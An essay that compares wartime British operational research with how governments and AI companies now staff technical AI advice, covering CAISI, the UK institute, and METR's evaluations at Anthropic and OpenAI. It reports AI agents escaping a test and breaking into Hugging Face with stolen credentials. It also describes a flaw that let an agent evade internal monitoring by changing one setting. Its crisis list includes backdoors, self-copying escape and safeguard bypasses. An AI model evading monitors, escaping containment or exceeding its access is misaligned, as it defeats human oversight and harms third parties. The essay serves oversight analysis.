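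Later writers have not agreed on the best target either. Meilinger describes one historian who studied German railway records and concluded that the railway plan was right because the German economy ran on coal, which travelled by rail, a reason the plan's supporters had missed. One of the official historians of British intelligence studied intercepted German signals and judged oil the better target. Haywood Hansell, who had helped to plan the American campaign, thought electricity should have come first.

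### Why some advice succeeded

The quality of the evidence does not explain these results, because Tizard lost despite having better figures than Cherwell, and Zuckerman won with evidence that well-informed people could disagree about.

Having a rival close to the prime minister hurt Tizard, but Zuckerman succeeded with the railway plan even though Churchill opposed it. Zuckerman had powerful supporters. Tedder, now Eisenhower's deputy, had come to trust his views in the Mediterranean, and Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces for the invasion, also stood by him. Tizard had no sponsor of comparable power in the bombing dispute. Zuckerman also took part in the discussions himself, from the air force's bombing committee up to the Defence Committee of the War Cabinet.

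Prior commitments probably mattered more. The Admiralty could form larger convoys from the ships it already had, and return to smaller convoys if losses rose. Tizard was questioning a campaign for which Britain was already building thousands of aircraft. Zuckerman wanted to interrupt that campaign, but only for a few months, to help an invasion that the Allies had already decided to launch.

The disputes also differed in how openly people discussed the moral choice. In 1944 ministers weighed French lives against the safety of the invasion, and better evidence about bombing accuracy helped because it reduced the number of deaths they expected. In 1942 Tizard and Blackett mostly disputed how many homes the bombers could destroy. They could show that Cherwell had exaggerated the benefit, but this left open whether the policy would have been right had his figures been correct.

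### Nobody to compare the Commands

Each section answered to one commander, so none was responsible for asking whether its commander's aircraft would do more good elsewhere. The clearest case was the dispute over long-range bombers. According to *Closing the Mid-Atlantic Air Gap*, Coastal Command and the Admiralty wanted them to protect shipping, while Bomber Command and the Air Ministry, with Churchill's support, wanted them to attack Germany.

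Blackett compared what one Liberator, an American long-range bomber, could achieve in each role. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) points out that this took only simple arithmetic. Blackett estimated that a Liberator flying from Iceland would save at least half a dozen merchant ships in a working life of about 30 sorties. If it bombed Berlin instead, it would drop less than 100 tons of bombs, destroy some houses and kill perhaps two dozen people.

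The American analysts' figures make his first estimate plausible. Between August and December 1942, U-boats in contact with a North Atlantic convoy torpedoed an average of 1.75 ships a day if the convoy had no air cover and 0.60 if it had some. The air cover averaged four sorties a day, so each sortie saved about 0.3 of a ship, and 30 sorties would save about nine. The true number would be lower, because many aircraft would escort convoys that no U-boat had found, and some torpedoed ships stayed afloat.

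Even so, Blackett worked for one side in the dispute. McCue thinks Blackett's analyses had no influence because the choice also involved doctrine, morality, and rivalry between services and between allies. McCue also thinks the Allies reached roughly the right answer only because the United States insisted on how they should use American-built bombers.

The Admiralty's preferences were not always sound either. In January 1943 the First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, urged the Cabinet to bomb the French ports where U-boats sheltered under thick concrete. Harris protested that this would waste effort, and for once Blackett's analysis supported him. The British and American air forces flew 3,568 bomber sorties against the bases between January and May and lost 98 aircraft, but no bomb ever penetrated a U-boat shelter in any of these ports.

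Even within the bombing campaign, the work was divided between Bomber Command's section, which measured where the bombs fell, and a separate department, R.E.8, which used its knowledge of raids on Britain to estimate how much production the Germans had lost. This made sense because the two tasks required different expertise, but it meant that Harris's own scientists did not judge whether the campaign was achieving its purpose.

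The Air Ministry's history of operational research borrows a remark that Tizard made about something else, describing a body that was healthy enough but had "no head to control its overall rate of activity and growth". In November 1943, when Britain had already been building its bomber force for years, the Chiefs of Staff gained a Joint Technical Warfare Committee, which brought the services' scientific advisers together with senior officers. Sir George Thomson, the Air Ministry's adviser, said that the committee should supply data and not try to "fight a General's battle for him".

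Cherwell's Statistical Section was well placed to compare the services because it dealt with the whole war effort. But it served Churchill alone, and Cherwell had strong opinions about bombing. A central adviser could advise on questions that fell between the Commands, but his mistakes would affect every Command, so other scientists needed a chance to check his figures before ministers relied on them.

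### Slessor and "strategy by slide rule"

Slessor thought commanders, not scientists, should make such choices. He had been an air planner before he led Coastal Command, and according to Connolly (2001) he drafted the compromise that broke the Anglo-American deadlock over strategy at the Casablanca conference in January 1943. Soon afterwards, Blackett and E. J. Williams recommended sending more bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which the boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic. Slessor opposed this, even though his own Command would have received the aircraft.

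He later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts". He accepted that nobody could fight a modern war without statistics. But the Bay offensive was a bitterly contested battle, and he thought it dangerous to imagine that anyone could forecast the result, or choose the weapons for it, "by doing sums". He did not think "strategy by slide rule" could replace a commander's experience of war.

McCue replies that Blackett and Williams had already made correct forecasts about convoys and depth charges, and that their predictions about the Bay were more right than wrong. Slessor was less hostile at other times. Weapons and Warfare notes that he praised "strategy by slide-rule" in his foreword to Waddington's book. In May 1943 he also told the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee that events in the Bay had vindicated the calculations in a similar American plan.

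He was right that the enemy could spoil a calculation. After the U-boats resumed crossing the Bay under water that August, aircraft sank far fewer of them than anyone would have forecast from the spring's results. But a commander who decides how many aircraft to send is also forecasting, even if he never writes the forecast down, and a change in the enemy's tactics can make it just as wrong. If the scientists have written out their calculation, the staff can at least see which assumption has failed, such as how long a U-boat spends on the surface.

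## Staffing technical AI advice in governments

Sir Richard Peirse asked for scientists at Bomber Command in August 1941 and had them the following month. Under the exchange scheme US agencies now use to borrow outside experts, they would probably have arrived between November and February. Anyone who needed the highest security clearance might well have arrived after Harris replaced Peirse. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dickins and Roberts already worked for the government, whereas most people who understand advanced AI systems do not.

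The modern hiring times come from *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. The study examines how much surge capacity the United States had, meaning the ability to bring outside experts into government service quickly and for a short time.

### Seven crises and eight kinds of specialist

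The researchers first asked people who work on AI security to suggest possible crises. They kept those that could plausibly happen within two to five years, that were clearly a federal responsibility, and in which AI specialists could add a good deal to the government's existing response. Other experts then reviewed the descriptions. Seven remained:

1. A company releases a model that can work out the gaps in US spy satellite coverage from public information.
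2. A military warning system raises threat levels on unreliable data and bypasses the analysts who are supposed to check it.
3. A foreign state triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on, in an AI system that defends the power grid.
4. An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
5. Hackers steal and publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of a system that is good at biological design.
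6. Someone gets round a model's safeguards, uses it to create a pathogen and releases it.
7. A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to persuade people to put it in a reservoir.

In the power-grid case, operators notice odd fluctuations while the defensive system reports normal operation. Leaving the system on may help the attackers, but switching it off would remove the only automatic watch over the whole grid, perhaps during an attack. The specialists in this story mostly diagnose and repair the system. But whoever decides whether to switch it off also needs to know how strong the evidence of sabotage is, and judging that is much closer to what Blackett's analysts did.

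O’Brien and colleagues sort the specialists into eight categories and list which ones each crisis would need. The last column below counts those lists.

| Kind of specialist | Typical work in a crisis | Crises that need them |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and where it fails | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Explain and control a model's behaviour | 6 |
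| Multi-agent safety | Study how several AI systems affect one another | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitor computing use, roll back or shut down a system | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Secure weights and remove backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or leaked data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Stop users getting round safeguards | 0 |

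These counts are rough. It is odd that none of the seven lists includes the last category, since the pathogen case begins when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. But evaluators appear in all seven lists and safety researchers in six, so a government that can afford only a small permanent team should probably start with them.

All eight categories are technical specialties, and none covers the ability to advise. The officials interviewed did describe a similar ability, translating between specialists. They said this often required people with outstanding knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, who were exceedingly rare. Two groups of experts usually can't develop a common language before a crisis ends. Blackett wanted scientists at headquarters partly to translate between the laboratories and the staff.

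### Where the experts work

The study found that most of the relevant expertise was outside government. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The federal government had small teams spread across the Commerce Department, the national laboratories, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but some soon left.

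This map is only a best guess, because the government had no complete list of its own AI experts, companies were reluctant to describe theirs, and people changed jobs every few months. The researchers also counted only US citizens, because others cannot normally get a security clearance. That excludes much of the field, since most people in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad.

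Pay is one reason so few AI experts work for the government. Most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while median pay for software engineers in the AI industry is more than $500,000. Both figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration. Few people would take such a pay cut for a career in government, but more might take it for a few weeks in an emergency, especially if their usual employer made up the difference.

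### Hiring, clearances and shares

Ordinary federal hiring is slow because it requires open competition. O'Brien and colleagues looked for legal ways to hire without it and thought three were the most promising.

| Route | Who can use it | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes for-profit companies; the lender can recall its employee at any time |
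| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Could be fast, but needs internal review | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular employees |
| Schedule A | Depends on the category; often anyone | Weeks or months | Government pays the full salary; some appointments last 60 days at most |

They say that even these quicker routes routinely take three to six months. That estimate is most reliable for the IPA, because the agency and the lending organisation have to negotiate an agreement. Elsewhere they suggest that in a crisis an agency could make some Schedule A appointments within days or a couple of weeks.

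The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets the lending organization keep paying its employee, so the government can get an expert at no cost. An agency could use it to borrow someone from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but not from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A similar rule would have suited the US Navy in 1942, when its first analysts were on Columbia University's payroll. The IPA suits AI less well because companies hold so much of the knowledge.

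Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. Agencies can save several months by granting interim clearances, but some restrict the work of people who hold them so tightly that there is little point. Some agencies also reject applicants over drug use that others would overlook, which could rule out some of the many candidates who live in San Francisco. An AI expert without a clearance would have as little access to the evidence as the wartime technical establishments had.

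Money is a smaller obstacle to granting security clearances than the shortage of investigators and time. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000. Clearing 200 people, the number of scientific officers in the RAF's commands in March 1945, would therefore cost about $1 million.

The third barrier is conflict of interest. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and a federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or an outside employer's. Few people would sell their shares for a month's service. The government can make someone a "special government employee", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside salary, but the criminal law still applies. So if a company's model escaped, a researcher who owned shares in that company might not be allowed to advise on shutting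 the model down.

Conflict-of-interest rules address a real problem. An adviser who owns shares in an AI company has a more obvious reason to play down its faults than a wartime scientist who worked for the ministry that built the equipment. Hiring from a rival company doesn't solve this, since the rival may profit if the government shuts down a competitor. The agency could ask for a waiver, or it could have the company's own staff explain the system and someone without shares judge what they say. The second option seems safer, but it works only if the person judging knows enough to notice when the explanation is incomplete.

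Many of the rules on personal shareholdings do not apply to contractors, and an agency with a standing contract can bring them in within weeks. But contractors may not make decisions reserved for the government, and the agency must have AI experts on its own staff to assess their work.

It also needs someone who can choose them. The study found that hiring managers often knew too little about AI to judge candidates, and that they could not rely on advanced degrees because some of the best researchers have none. An agency then usually needs a few weeks to give a new hire a pass, a computer and access to its files, which is longer than it took Flying Training Command to get a whole section in March 1944.

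### The proposed reserve corps

Flying Training Command got its section so quickly because the scientists were already in government service. An AI emergency could be over in three weeks, so a government has to hire and clear its experts beforehand. O’Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps, which would work as follows:

1. Congress passes a law creating the corps, or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, sets it up under Schedule A.
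2. One agency opens an office to run it, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator".
3. The office recruits people from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres, using the eight categories to see which skills are missing.
4. It starts their security clearances at once and settles their conflicts of interest as far as possible. They stay in their normal jobs.
5. Reservists and officials train together, perhaps twice a year, on simulated crises.
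6. When an agency asks for help, the office calls up the people it needs as special government employees. They receive federal pay, which their employers may top up, and their jobs are protected while they are away.

At five days a week, 130 days of work covers half a year, which is long enough for most of the seven crises. Members of the scheme would also keep up with the technology in their ordinary work, which avoids one weakness of the RAF's abandoned post-war reserve.

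Reservists would know less about how the government works, a weakness Harris saw in short attachments. A reservist might understand the AI model perfectly and still not know which official can order a shutdown, or what that official already believes. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves were especially prone to this confusion, which is why the plan includes joint training. Two exercises a year would help, but the analysts at Bomber Command met the staff every day. A reserve would probably work best if it reinforced a permanent team that already knew the staff, as scientists did when they joined an established wartime section.

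The study presents the exercises mainly as training, but an agency could also use them to see who is good at the work, as Dowding did in 1939.

The hardest problem is getting people released. A company whose model has caused a crisis will need its best safety researchers itself, and other developers will need theirs to check their own models for the same fault. A lender can end an IPA assignment at any time, and under the plan the coordinator has no obvious way to compel a company to release a reservist. The wartime sections also had to compete for scientists, but Britain could direct its scientists to war work. Without that power, a modern reserve would need more members than the coordinator expected to use.

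The researchers do not choose an agency to run the corps. The White House has prestige, but its programmes often disappear when the president changes. The Department of Energy has many scientists but does not mainly deal with emergencies. Homeland Security does, but several researchers at frontier developers said they would be less willing to work for it. The government's AI testing centre at the Commerce Department understands the technology best but had the fewest people.

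Salvador and colleagues made a similar proposal for part-time service of up to 130 days a year. They suggested that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to pilot a "Tech Force Reserve". They mainly wanted the government to use AI faster, while O'Brien and colleagues were thinking about disasters, so the idea of a reserve appeals to people with different priorities.

### What the United States has done since

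Four initiatives have followed or overlapped with these proposals.

| Initiative | Announced | Members | Numbers and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | December 2025 | Technologists serving one or two years | About 500 at work in November 2026; first goal 1,000 |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | June 2026 | Outside AI experts on call | No size set; OPM had until 3 October to begin work on it |
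| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | June 2026 | Experienced technical and policy staff | No target in the launch announcement; recruiting from June |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Senior officials | Four named members, including its leader |

Tech Force is the only one with a substantial headcount. OPM announced it on 15 December 2025, after a year in which the government shed more than 300,000 jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). More than a dozen companies joined as partners. Salvador and colleagues report that over 35,000 people expressed interest within a month. Eleven months after the launch, about 500 engineers had started, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well".

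The figures suggest that the government had more trouble selecting and placing people than attracting them, although expressing interest is easy and many of the 35,000 may have been unsuitable. Agencies have to pay the engineers from their own budgets, which may also have slowed hiring.

Tech Force already has more than twice as many people as the RAF's commands had scientific officers, but most of its members do a different job. They are largely early-career technologists who improve agencies' software and help them adopt AI. Youth need not be a drawback if someone experienced chooses the problems, as Smeed did for Dyson. Tech Force recruits its managers from private companies, so they should know the technology, but they may take longer to learn which questions matter to the agency.

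The programme is becoming more specialised. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes the programme's military branch, which began recruiting in June, and *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that other departments may get their own. An executive order of 2 June also told OPM to expand Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. These efforts give OPM practice in hiring technical people in large numbers, but they don't create a team that could advise on a dangerous model.

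The Strategic Reserve comes much closer to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed. President Trump ordered it on 5 June in a memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told OPM to work with Homeland Security and, within 120 days, "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems as needed.

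Under that wording, OPM could have met the deadline by holding a planning meeting, and the president set no date for a working reserve. The public text also omits what would make a reserve fast: advance clearances, a way to handle shareholdings, joint exercises, and someone with authority to call people up. OPM does not appear to have announced a launch by early December. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, although officials were also to write a classified annex, which may assign responsibility for it.

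Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government offices, launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June, according to its own *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. It wanted to place experienced people in federal offices as soon as possible, without waiting for the reserve. A private body can advertise and interview faster than an agency can, and it can spend time matching people to offices. But the government still controls clearances and access to secret records, so a fellow selected in two weeks may wait months to see anything important.

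Unlike the other three, the Super Intelligence Force has a direct line to the president. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

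None of the four is an AI researcher. Their task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others. They could still become important in an emergency because they can reach the president and one of them runs federal hiring. For now the body resembles a wartime committee of senior officers with no section working for it. Whether it can judge technical evidence will depend on whom the members ask and whether those people can speak to Clayton directly.

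### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is the permanent American body for testing advanced models. It had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025, according to the study from the Institute for Law & AI and its partners, and one interviewee called it the government's leading group for assessing AI. Its staff had expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. They tested models for dangerous abilities and studied backdoors and ways to bypass safeguards. CAISI has voluntary agreements with frontier developers that let it test their models.

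CAISI is therefore about as big as Coastal Command's section at its largest, though it serves a whole government rather than one headquarters. A group that small can achieve a good deal, as Coastal Command's scientists did, but they studied only one campaign. A few dozen people cannot keep up with several developers, foreign models and a national emergency at once.

Britain's AI Security Institute grew faster. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million to spend, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In the taskforce's first progress report that September, Hogarth wrote that the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, and some of the most senior came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

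CAISI stayed much smaller than the British institute, and low government pay does not explain the difference. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, close to the ceiling on most federal salaries in the United States. Researchers in London have fewer extremely well-paid alternatives than those in San Francisco, which must help the institute recruit. But the British government also gave it a large budget and the prime minister's backing from the start. CAISI had no basis in statute, as Salvador and colleagues point out, and the administration froze most federal hiring in 2025.

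British departments can also take people on secondment from companies, while CAISI cannot use the IPA to borrow staff from a frontier developer. The British institute therefore has a wider choice of researchers, but it must still ensure that those on secondment do not help evaluate their employers' models.

The two bodies also differ in how close they are to the person who decides, though both belong to civilian departments. A finding by CAISI would normally go through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary before it reached the president. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. The role gives Leung the kind of direct access that Dickins had to Harris, with a much larger team to supply the evidence. This arrangement carries some of the risk that Cherwell posed, but less if the institute's staff can see and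 challenge what the adviser tells the prime minister.

### Whether expertise earned CAISI a seat

In June 2026 the US government had to decide who would assess the most capable models before their release. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed ministers and bankers that spring because it could find and exploit software flaws. CAISI was an obvious candidate because it was already testing models for such abilities.

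The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the job instead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They were to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and arrange for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing a model with other trusted partners. They had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

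The order does not mention CAISI. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough for the scheme to cover, after consulting a shorter list of officials that includes no one from Commerce. Commerce's limited role in designing the scheme was added late. The commerce secretary was missing from the May draft, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The national security memorandum that followed three days later gave Commerce no task.

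The NSA was a reasonable choice because it has many more hacking experts than CAISI and can compare a model's methods with secret knowledge of what foreign states can do. Blackett's argument about secret records also implies that an intelligence agency should run a classified test. The NSA's AI centre works with CAISI, so CAISI's staff may contribute more than the order suggests.

The argument is weaker for the other two leaders. Horizon notes that the Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos, and that it was unclear which of its offices would do the work. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. If the president had assigned the work according to technical knowledge of AI models, CAISI would surely have ranked above the Treasury. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called in the heads of the largest banks on the day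 Anthropic announced Mythos and pressed for faster action.

OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. They had an interest in this because they already had agreements with CAISI, but their objection to the NSA also had merit. Part of the NSA's job is to break into foreign computers, so it may want to use the abilities it is assessing, which could make it slow to tell others what it has found.

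The legal powers of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his standing with the president brought CAISI back into the discussion within weeks. Its research had little to do with this. Lutnick used his power over exports to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the company took Mythos and its sister model Fable offline for a time. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published on 18 June, describes Lutnick as back in favour and leading talks abroad on access to advanced models, while CAISI's Chris Fall held technical meetings in Washington. CAISI depended on Lutnick much as Zuckerman's plan for the French railways had depended on Tedder's support.

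In the same dispute, nobody had settled who should receive warnings about AI models. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing. Axios reported that businesses trusted Bessent, and that trust may have mattered more to Amazon than who was officially responsible. A treasury secretary who receives such a warning needs to be able to call CAISI's evaluators the same day. But Bessent was already quarrelling with the national cyber director over how involved the Treasury should be, and several of the White House's technical advisers had left or were about to leave.

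## Safety advisers inside AI companies

In an AI emergency, much of the most useful evidence would be inside the company that built the model. Government evaluators can test how a model behaves, but they may not know how the company trained it, what its own staff use it for, or which warnings its monitoring missed. A chief executive could get advice from the company's own safety staff, government testers, and outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that the company has let in to test its models or review its claims about risk.

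In the table, METR's work at Anthropic is the example of an outside evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the example of a government tester.

| Adviser | Who pays | What they see | Whom they can tell | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | The company, often partly in shares | Most of what their work requires | Managers, executives, the company's oversight bodies | What the company approves |
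| Outside evaluator | Donors | Internal data and staff, with limits | The company, lawmakers, the public | Its conclusions, after the company's redactions |
| Government tester | Taxpayers | Models, sometimes without their usual safeguards | Ministers, the company, the public | Reports on its tests |

METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it a large amount of free access to their models. The AI Security Institute is one of its funders, so the last two rows of the table are not completely separate. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. With that funding it can risk offending a company, although it still needs the company to give it access.

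### How METR got into Anthropic

METR first worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. An agent could change a single setting to make the system mislabel the agent's activity, which then mostly escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Blackett gave a similar reason for putting scientists in a headquarters, where they could see how equipment performed in use.

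The terms of METR's work have changed quickly. When METR's staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, they saw only the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

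Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says that the team had six members, with company computers and desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also says that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept the right to redact.

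### A twofold acceleration, with most of the evidence missing

In its largest study at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If the speed-up is large, each new model arrives sooner, and the company and the government have less time to find its faults.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied test results for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on headcount and computing power. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

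METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

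Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

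METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI the company would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace. This guess is the least certain part of the assessment, and readers cannot check how METR arrived at it.

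METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check those conclusions. The terms of the work allowed Anthropic to redact any information that was not already public, and the company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

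Safety is a respectable reason for the redactions. If the evidence showed which methods had made research faster, publishing it could help other developers speed up too and increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell how many of them were needed for safety. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, which makes its absence matter more.

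METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under Larnder's rules at Coastal Command, by contrast, outside readers could not know that a section had rewritten its report to hide a mistake. Anthropic could improve the arrangement further by showing the full version to a government tester, who could say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

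### What the August report left out

Anthropic said in its August risk report that its AI model, Claude, was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of the report, the company also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

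The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given such large uncertainty. As Brinsa reports, METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing the speed-up as about twofold. That seems fair, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have led readers to think the company was well below that level. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low,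 as the company had said, but those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The review may have hastened the announcement, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

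METR had criticised Anthropic before, reporting in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

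Critics still doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few people, holds only authority that Anthropic can withdraw, and has social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The reviews of May and November show that METR published unwelcome findings despite these ties, but not whether it softened any. Gyges is clearly right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority.

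### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with three of its own researchers began with an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, but they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published a detailed report in late August.

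On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not say what the information was.

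The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, without giving more details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

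OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to help an outside investigator could easily send more than a manager had approved, and a company that disliked the investigation could then enforce a rule it usually ignored. OpenAI did not break off relations with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of another three-week test, in which one of its staff and one from Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. This counts slightly in the company's favour, though much of the work may have been done before the dismissals.

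The three researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Colleagues who do not know which message to METR broke the rules will probably send fewer messages, including ones METR needs. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand what its staff may show an evaluator, and by letting someone other than their managers judge alleged breaches.

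### The British institute as a tester

Britain's AI Security Institute can take a finding to ministers without a company's permission. Developers have generally given it access to their models voluntarily. The detailed terms do not appear to be public, so it is hard to say what the institute may examine or how much a developer can keep out of its reports.

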